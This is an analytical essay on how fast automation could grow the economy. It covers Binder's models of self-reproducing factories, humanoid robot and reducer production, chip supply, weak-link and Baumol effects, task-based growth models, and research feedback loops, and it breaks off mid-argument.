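Today's economy makes very little of what a machine workforce would need. Firms worldwide install about $16.7 billion worth of industrial robots a year, according to *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. This is a record, but less than 0.02% of world output. If machines became able to do all human work tomorrow, existing plants would first have to build the steel mills, machine shops and robot factories that could then double every year, so machine labour could stay scarce for years after it became cheap.

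### From a small start to a doubled economy

Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model. Each year investors put a share i of GDP into factories that run without people. The factories reinvest everything they make, so their capital K grows at the self-reproduction rate g, on top of what investors add. If the rest of the economy keeps producing a constant output Y, then

yearly change in K = gK + iY

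Starting from nothing, the automated factories' capital after t years is

K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once these factories make as much as the rest of the economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, they need capital of kY. Setting K equal to kY and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i)

Binder sets k at 3, roughly the ratio of capital to output in the United States today. The largest plausible i is about 13%, which is what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing. The first doubling then takes this many years:

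| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

At a growth rate of 0.6, the automated factories double every 14 months, but the whole economy takes four and a half years to double for the first time. With 13% invested, the new factories add 6% to GDP after one year, 17% after two and 72% after four. The economy's second doubling takes less than two years.

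The amount invested affects the wait much less than the growth rate does. At a growth rate of 0.6, cutting investment from 13% of GDP to 0.1% makes the wait less than three times as long, because starting smaller adds only a few doublings.

Two of these inputs look wrong, and correcting them changes the wait in opposite directions. Factories whose capital grows by 0.6 a year out of their own output must make at least $0.60 a year per dollar of capital, so their k cannot be above 1.7. The ratio of 3 describes an economy full of houses and offices. Using 1.7 shortens the wait from 4.5 years to 3.6. The 13% also looks too high, because most of it replaces capital that wears out, and the rest of the economy would shrink if investors diverted all of it. If they diverted 5% instead, the first doubling would take about five years even with the lower k.

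### Industry by industry

Binder's fuller model divides the US economy into 71 industries, each of which can make only as much as its installed capital allows. A computer then searches for the investment plan that most quickly reaches the fastest-growing mix of industries. The model holds household consumption and foreign trade at current levels and puts all remaining output into expansion.

Over a long enough period, the quickest way for the planner to get more of anything, whether electricity or shoes, is to build up the mix of goods that grows fastest and switch production at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long trip it is quicker to take the motorway even if neither the start nor the destination is on it.

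Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses them to measure the size of the whole economy because everything else needs energy. This table shows how long each doubling of utilities takes, in years, after including the cost of robots and computing:

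| Operating hours | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Emergency (day and night) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Free labour would shorten the first doubling at current hours only slightly, from 4.3 years to 4.1. Robots are a small part of the capital the economy has to build.

These figures assume that a power station produces electricity as soon as builders have the materials. The next table adds an average wait between spending on new capital and using it, and limits how much of GDP people invest. It gives the years to the first doubling of utilities at emergency hours:

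| Share of GDP invested | No wait | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible. With half of GDP invested and a six-month wait, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Investing more than 70% of GDP doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

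But at today's rate of about 20%, the first doubling takes almost six years even with no wait. A one-year average wait is also realistic for projects that take two years to build.

Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most are houses, shops, offices and hospitals. People still use them, and they would be of little use for making steel.

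Binder's model assumes a planner who knows what every industry needs and so never builds the wrong factory, but real investors will make mistakes. It also starts with a mature automated economy, in which investors have already begun to redirect their money and robots already know how to build. The model leaves out the time needed to reach that point, which would lengthen the estimate. It also leaves out the investment that firms may have moved into automation before machines can do everything, which would shorten it. Even so, four to five years is better read as a fast case than as a central estimate, because it requires good planning and much more saving than today.

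### The robots that exist now

In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots are working about four years after full automation, and hundreds of millions after eight. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At this rate the stock doubles every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China, and IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Nearly all of these robots are arms that repeat a fixed movement, so they can't simply take over other jobs.

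Newer kinds of robot are multiplying faster. Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 and how quickly it has been doubling since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

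If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt this will happen, because it is much easier to raise production from hundreds to thousands than from 500,000 to a million. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because firms already use them for inspection and security.

Humanoid robot shipments have kept up the pace so far. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1* (2026) puts them at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts them at about 19,100. Both figures are nearly four times as high as a year earlier, so shipments are again doubling about every six months. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according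 to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

Few of these robots do the work that Binder's model needs. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year were used for entertainment, research and producing training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, which together make about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

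### How fast production can grow in an emergency

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than anyone could make, so current trends may be a poor guide to what would happen. To see how fast manufacturers can respond, Denain and Rivière look at weapons and other goods that governments urgently needed in wartime. A figure of 2 in the table means that production doubled each year.

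| Product | Yearly growth factor before | During the surge | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
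| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |

Denain and Rivière take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times from the most comparable cases. Applied to robots, this gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for established products such as arms and drones.

The range leaves out both the fastest case and the slowest. Leaving out drones seems right, since a factor of 1.32 is hard to reconcile with workshops that went from making almost no drones to more than 2 million a year. Leaving out synthetic rubber is harder to justify because, like useful humanoids, it was a new product with almost no existing industry. Its production grew very fast, but the United States still needed four years to build the industry, even with unlimited government money.

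Even the comparable cases may not apply to robots. Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, whereas nobody could order them to build robots in peacetime. But a robot that replaced manual workers would be worth far more than any of these products, so firms might invest more than governments did.

### Factories and gearboxes

The first delay is building new factories. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese firm with unlimited money could build one in six to nine months, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In the West it takes two years or more, but converting a car plant there takes only six to ten months. Ford, for example, took eight to ten months to switch its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

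Tesla recently converted car production lines at its plant in Fremont, California, to make a humanoid robot, Optimus. It built the last Model S and Model X cars there in early May 2026 and reported the first production-quality robots in October, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026). The conversion therefore took less than six months. Removing the old lines took 46 days of that, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

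Tesla will take longer to reach full output. It still has to sort out about 10,000 parts and production details and finish developing the hands, and it depends on China for rare-earth magnets. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives the target as 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. That would be five times the output Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world by then on current trends. Tesla hasn't said how many robots it makes now, and the first ones will collect training data instead of doing factory work.

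Space and staff would not be serious obstacles. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. The world already makes about 90 million vehicles a year. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

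Most parts are plentiful too. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, for example, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The tightest part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. This is how many humanoids the world's present output of each part could supply in a year if nobody else bought any:

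| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (for joints that carry weight, such as hips) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (often for elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (for tight spaces such as wrists) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) | 1.25 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Current reducer output is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025, so it is not holding production back yet. Reducers must be made with precision to within micrometres, but this doesn't require clean rooms, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. With a surge, they think it could rise 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

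The estimate is for a fairly simple robot with simple hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other firms copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The same expansion would then be enough for only about 2 to 5 million robots. Warehouse work may not need hands this complex, but many other jobs would.

### How many robots after three or four years

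Considering factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids could be built if demand surged at the end of 2027. They assume that production has reached 200,000 a year by then and that people still run the factories. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity. By the end of 2030, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million is possible only if things went unusually well.

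Everything in this section depends on the surge, which requires robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027. Forecasts that don't assume a surge are much lower. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects shipments of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Shipments would have to double about every 14 months to reach that level from the roughly 50,000 likely in 2026.

Binder cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030 as support for the model's robot numbers. The totals agree, but the support is weaker than it looks because Binder's robots all work in the United States, while Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole world and most humanoids now come from China. If production grew by a constant percentage each year, from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 7.5 million at the end of 2030, manufacturers would have made about 6 million humanoids by then. At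 the same growth rate, they would make another 15 million in 2031, bringing the total after four years to about 20 million, as in Binder's model.

Twenty million robots working around the clock at human speed would do the work of about 80 million people. That is half the US workforce but only about 2% of the world's, so machine labour would still not be abundant. At half speed, the robots would do the work of about 40 million people.

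A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. The participant compares them to Waymo's driverless cars, which already work but will need years to replace most taxis. This view is closer to Binder's than it sounds. Going from 50,000 humanoids to 100 million takes 11 doublings, which over 10 to 20 years means one every 11 to 22 months. Denain and Rivière give a range of 10 to 16 months per doubling for established products in a surge.

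The larger disagreement is about when to start counting the years. Today's humanoids may be the wrong machines, and a factory that makes 10,000 of them a year might have to start again with a better design. Binder calls this the open question in *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, and says that once engineers know which machines to build, making them at scale takes only a few years. The production estimates support this for simple humanoids, but not for a machine that nobody has designed.

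### Chips for the robots' minds

A robot also needs computing power. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, one server with eight AI chips can run about 30 robots around the clock. Twenty million robots would need about 670,000 of these servers, which would cost roughly $280 billion including the data centres. The industry can supply this, since spending on AI chips is already hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

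At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, however, each robot would need a hundred times as much computing. That would bring the bill to about $28 trillion, almost a year of US output. Chips would become the main obstacle until engineers found ways to run the same AI with less computing.

Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth, because they are a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs, and because the economy can start more chip plants earlier if they take longer to build. One commenter on the series objects that money may not be enough to scale up such a complex industry quickly, and that chips could become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling even if they aren't at the first. Binder concedes that the series has not examined chips in detail.

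Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. At the present rate, a hundredfold increase would take five years. The number of chips has risen more slowly, because part of the growth comes from better chips. Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so it excludes such improvements.

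Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, is a better test of how fast the industry can add capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the main supplier, the Taiwanese firm TSMC, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity should reach 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026). Packaging limited the supply of AI chips in late 2024, but capacity has roughly doubled every year since.

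High-bandwidth memory has since become the scarcest part. The three firms that make it have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have offered to pay for new production lines, but this has not yet ended the shortage.

Processors could be a harder limit later. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. They could therefore double production three times without new processor plants, by outbidding makers of phones and computers. A fourth doubling would need new plants and the specialised lithography machines used in them. The commenter expects trouble at that point, and Binder's input-output tables are too coarse to show whether the commenter is right.

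## What happens when some tasks still need people

The estimates of how fast machines could multiply assume that machines can do all the work of building more machines. If people still have to do some of it, the number of people may limit output no matter how many machines there are.

Suppose that an hour of work makes either one shirt or one haircut, that workers have 100 hours between them, and that customers want exactly one haircut for every shirt. They get 50 of each. If a machine lets a worker make ten shirts an hour, workers spend about 91 hours cutting hair and 9 hours making shirts, and customers get about 91 of each. Shirtmaking has become ten times as productive, but output has risen by only 82%. Even if shirts took no work, output could only double.

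A haircut now costs as much as ten shirts, and customers spend 91% of their money on haircuts, up from half. Services whose productivity hardly grows become more expensive relative to everything else and make up a growing share of the economy. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

In this example, haircuts are a weak link, which is an essential task that limits total output when it is scarce. In a second 1993 paper, Kremer named a model of such production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else limits output.

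### Automation as a race

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Leaving out general improvements in technology, output Y in their model follows

Y^(−r) = average of X^(−r) across all tasks

Here X is how much of a task the economy does, and r = (1 − σ)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. σ is assumed to be below one, so r is positive. A task with a very small X then adds a very large term to the average and pulls output towards zero.

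Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. With K machines and L workers, each automated task gets K/β machines and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, the income of capital relative to that of labour is

(β/(1 − β))² ÷ (K/L)

Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while adding machines lowers it, because the machines' output becomes cheap. If machines do half the tasks and there are two machines per worker, capital earns a third of all income. Doubling the number of machines would cut that share to a fifth. To bring it back to a third, firms would have to automate about another 9% of all tasks.

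The two forces can balance. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate and the capital share settles at about one third in Aghion, Jones and Jones's example. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 2%. Near-complete automation is therefore compatible with the Kaldor facts. But Aghion, Jones and Jones chose this path because it produces steady growth, and they acknowledge that economists don't know enough to derive it from anything else.

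### What free work would add

The same equation gives the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive. Under competition, a task's share of total cost equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. If tasks with a combined cost share of s become infinitely productive, their terms fall to zero and only 1 − s of the sum remains. Y^(−r) is therefore 1 − s times what it was, so output rises by the factor

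(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP. The table adds two larger shares.

| Work that becomes free | Share of cost | Output multiplied by, at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
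| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all inputs | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti give the gain from cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3 as 18%, but their formula gives 19%. At an elasticity of one or more, making even one task infinitely productive would make output infinite.

The assumed elasticity matters about as much as the share of work that AI takes over. In a journal article that Conversable Economist summarises, Jones counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs and finds a gain of only 19%. That figure implies an elasticity of 0.2, and at 0.3 the gain would be 35%.

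Jones and Tonetti choose a low value for σ because the usual estimates are an upper limit on it. Most estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, and part of that replacement happens because firms hand more tasks to machines. Substitution must be harder when the division of tasks is held fixed.

However, the formula makes cognitive work free without moving any office workers into the remaining tasks, as if they had all retired. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those tasks would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%, before any new investment. That assumption is optimistic about how well office workers would do jobs such as bricklaying, so the true increase should lie between the two figures.

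These gains are all one-off. Spread over 20 years, a 48% gain would add about two percentage points to annual growth. That would double the usual rate but still be far from explosive growth.

### A low forecast from 2024

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and it doesn't depend on weak links. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would change by the average cost saving. He estimated that about 20% of US work was exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested savings of about 27% of labour costs, or 14% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

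Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* Using Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence, they got a median of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. They also made a comparison with earlier waves of technology and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

The two papers' estimates differ because they use different figures for how much work AI would affect and how much it would save, and both inputs are now out of date. Binder objects that Acemoglu's low estimate essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. By August 2026, according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Acemoglu's estimate is still reasonable for what the AI of 2023 would have added, but it is no longer a useful forecast.

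Even so, the possible gain in output is small unless AI takes over much more than a narrow range of tasks. Suppose AI did the 4.6% of work in Acemoglu's estimate at no cost. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output would rise by only about 2%, or about 7% if all the workers it freed were equally useful elsewhere.

### Three possible endings

Jones and Tonetti consider what happens as machines take over more and more tasks. The long-run result depends on whether any tasks are left for people:

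| | Some tasks always need people | People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Machines do every task by some date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits output | The number of workers | Both workers and machines | The number of machines |
| Growth | Falls to the rate at which people improve | Steady or explosive | Explosive |
| Capital share of income | Falls to zero | Stays at about 36% | Rises to 100% |

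People may keep some work for several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. If such work makes up 5% of tasks and machines do the other 95% at no cost, output rises to 3.6 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.3, plus whatever the freed workers can add. After that, growth depends on people getting better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume they improve by 0.5% a year, so growth would eventually be much slower than it is today.

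When machines do every task, growth explodes because the economy becomes an AK model in which A keeps rising, as in Nordhaus's example.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti use a simulation to see how quickly these endings might arrive. The simulated economy spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises and research gets more money. But ideas also become harder to find. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

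In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The simulated paths look the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over all tasks, nearly all, or all but 3%. If this simulation is right, nobody could tell from growth statistics in our lifetimes which of these outcomes to expect.

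In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as computers have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. These figures come from the March 2026 draft. Jones showed somewhat higher figures in a talk that May, and Bayesian Investor gives 13% growth in 2040 for this case.

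The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year, about twice the rate at which US income per person has grown since then, so the American economy is not on this path. The 2060 date is better read as meaning that growth would explode about 40 years after machines of every kind began to improve like computers.

To explain why the simulations differ so much, Jones and Tonetti use a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above one, growth explodes. Below one, it settles at a steady rate. As a rough guide,

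Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It is 1.7% in the first simulation and about 4% in the second. With people improving by 0.5% a year and total output growing by 3%, Φ is about 1 in the first simulation and 2 in the second. In the full model, Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, although it takes centuries to get close.

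Small changes in the inputs completely change this long-run result. The automation rate comes from uncertain estimates by ChatGPT. Halving it, with everything else unchanged, lowers Φ to about 0.6, and growth settles at between 1 and 2% a year. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts Φ to 1.3, and growth explodes. The first simulation's slow start is more believable than its implications for the next century, because the slow start mostly continues the trend of the past 70 years.

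The main dispute is whether that trend will continue. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), which responds to an earlier draft, Dominic Coey argues that weak links largely explain why economists forecast so much less growth than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but rejects its automation rate, because the data behind it end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI that can learn many kinds of task. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

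The disagreement is therefore mainly about engineering. If a single system learned to do most of the remaining tasks within a few years, neither simulation would describe the result, because in both, machines take over tasks gradually, from easiest to hardest.

### The hardest tasks decide the date

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over harder ones as technology advances. Full automation arrives when machines can do the most complex task, so its date is hard to predict from progress on the others.

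Suppose the difficulty of a task is the computing power it requires, and that the power available doubles every year. If 99% of tasks need at most 1,000 times today's computing power, machines can do them within ten years. If the hardest task needs a million times today's power, full automation takes 20 years, even if machines could do the other 99% of tasks tomorrow.

There may also be no hardest task. If half of all tasks need more than 1,000 times today's computing power, a quarter need more than a million times, and so on without end, the share left to people halves every ten years but never reaches zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed this constant rate of automation. Korinek and Suh find that wages can then rise forever if enough tasks are very hard. If task complexity has an upper limit, wages collapse once machines reach it. They can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment,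 because displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs with too little capital.

The model can't show which of these is true. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after five years and after 20, but they assume both dates. Jones and Tonetti fit their curve of task difficulty to data from four years between 1950 and 2023. The curve is least reliable for the tasks that nobody has yet automated, which are the ones that matter here.

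### Work that growth doesn't need

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that every task is essential and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for unhindered growth. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo assumes that computers can do both. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computers are worth more in other uses.

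A job can survive without slowing growth. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo suggests growth could continue without many of today's jobs, so nobody may ever bother to automate them. Live music might be an example, since a world with ten times as many factories could manage with the same number of violinists, even if a computer could replace them.

When people have to do some essential tasks, as in the first of Jones and Tonetti's endings, they eventually earn all the income. In Restrepo's model, where machines can do all the essential tasks, people's share of income falls to zero, even if many of them still have jobs, because output keeps growing with computing power while wages stay tied to the cost of that computing power.

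The level of those wages is very uncertain. On the estimate Binder takes from Carlsmith, a $425,000 server does the work of about 130 people, or $3,300 of equipment per person. If its owner has to recover the cost in three years, replacing a worker costs about $1,100 a year plus electricity. If matching the brain takes a hundred times as much computing, the top of Carlsmith's range, the equipment costs about $110,000 a year per worker. Wages near the cost of computing could therefore mean destitution or a good salary, and the lower figure would fall further as computers got cheaper.

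Before machines can do everything, weak links can be good for workers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and doing it faster makes the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) also argues that bottlenecks and falling prices could leave workers better off.

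Restrepo defines AI as able to do all valuable work, which allows for what Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call a rigorous treatment of the subject. But this definition also excludes the possibility that worries Jones and Tonetti most, that there is an essential task machines can't do at any price.

### Can freed workers do the last task?

Binder thinks that even an essential task of this kind would not limit growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Binder expects that engineers would probably have worked out how to automate the last task by then.

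The arithmetic is correct and even a little conservative. The task model gives twentyfold growth if production needs all tasks in fixed proportions and each task employs the same number of workers. If the elasticity is 0.3 and the automated tasks become practically free, output can grow 72-fold. Moving workers to the tasks that still need people contributes a factor of 20, and the formula for free work contributes a factor of 3.6.

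But the argument assumes that freed workers are as good at the last task as the people already doing it. The next table shows the results without this assumption, when one worker in 20 does the last task at the start.

| Freed workers' productivity at the last task, compared with existing workers | Growth limit, fixed proportions | Growth limit, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20-fold | 72-fold |
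| Half | 10.5-fold | 38-fold |
| A tenth | 2.9-fold | 10-fold |
| Zero | No growth | 3.6-fold |

Output can still double more than three times even if the workers who switch to the last task are half as productive. Binder's argument fails only if almost nobody can learn the job, or if the last task already employs many people. If a fifth of the workforce does it from the start and tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, output can grow at most fivefold instead of 20-fold.

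The kind of tasks left therefore matters more than the number. If Moravec's paradox holds, machines will have most trouble with things nearly everyone can do, such as handling awkward objects in a cluttered room, so most freed workers could do these tasks well. AI could also direct inexperienced workers through cameras and microphones, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest. By contrast, most people wouldn't become good at negotiating business deals even with practice.

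Rewiring a building is somewhere in between. Most people could learn to do it, but an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four to five years. An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in a little over four years. Without faster training, a shortage of electricians could hold back construction well before there was no one left to retrain.

Mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities, the part of the economy that builds machines, employ roughly 22 million Americans. If machines did 95% of their work, the remaining tasks would occupy only about 1.1 million people at today's level of output. Moving the other workers to those tasks would let these industries produce up to 20 times as much, and hiring people from the rest of the economy would raise that limit further, as long as all these workers could learn the tasks.

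The strongest part of Binder's case about physical output is that much of the work people keep doing, like that of his doctors and babysitters, may not be needed to build machines. Of Jones and Tonetti's five examples, only rewiring and perhaps negotiating have much to do with building a factory. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to remain after 2030, but mostly not in human labour that industrial expansion requires.

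Abundant machine labour is not enough for explosive growth in consumption if some services still need people and other goods are poor substitutes for them. Suppose that these services account for 20% of both household spending and workers, and that the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is 0.3. If machines made everything else free and every worker moved into these services, real consumption could rise at most about tenfold. Machines could keep producing more goods, but households would value the extra goods less and less, and nearly all their spending would go to the services that need people.

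Binder accepts that human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods, and gives babysitting and singing as examples of jobs that we may want people to keep. But wanting a person to do a job is a weaker limit than needing one, because a parent who prefers a human babysitter at twice the price of a robot may choose the robot when the human costs 50 times as much. If enough customers switched, the elasticity for these services would be well above 0.3, and the ceiling on consumption would be higher or disappear.

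## What automated research adds

Some essential tasks may stay with people only because nobody has yet invented a machine that does them cheaply. Machines that do research could speed up those inventions and then keep improving all the other machines. How much they would add depends first on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Charles Jones's β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, a stock of ideas B grows at the rate R × B^(−β), where R is research effort. Doubling R doubles the growth rate at first. The rate then falls back as the stock grows, and the stock ends up 2^(1/β) times as large as it would have been.

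That gain differs enormously between fields. The values of β in this table are the ones that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a study of research by AI:

| Field | β | Effort needed to keep pace once the stock has doubled | Lasting gain from doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times |
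| AI software | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| All other technology | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 1.25 times |

The 32-fold gain in chips would take decades to arrive in full, because chips improve much more slowly than AI software. But the fields in which AI companies work matter so much to the argument because, as the table shows, a burst of extra research brings large gains there and only modest ones in the rest of the economy.

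### Four loops

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement dates back to at least the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues recall this in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short account of their model for general readers. Their model extends the feedback loop to include the rest of the economy.

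How much research AI can do depends on effective computing, which is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the quality of the software. Better software or better chips therefore mean more research on both. Research on other technology raises output, and a richer economy buys more chips. Growth becomes hyperbolic if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

The symbols mean:

- **fY**: the share of the work of making goods and services that AI does.
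- **fS, fH, fA**: AI's share of the research on software, on chips (hardware) and on all other technology.
- **βS, βH, βA**: how quickly ideas get harder to find in each of those fields.
- **α**: the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings, about one third.

If effective computing rises by 1%, output rises by fY%. Research effort on software rises by fS%, which eventually makes software fS/βS% better, and chips improve by fH/βH% in the same way. Other technology improves by fA/βA%, which raises output by one and a half times as much because a richer economy also builds more ordinary capital. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for this extra capital. All four gains increase effective computing, and if they add up to more than 1%, each round of gains is bigger than the one before.

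With the values of β above, the terms are fY, fS, 5 × fH and 0.48 × fA. Anyone can now work out how much automation an explosion needs:

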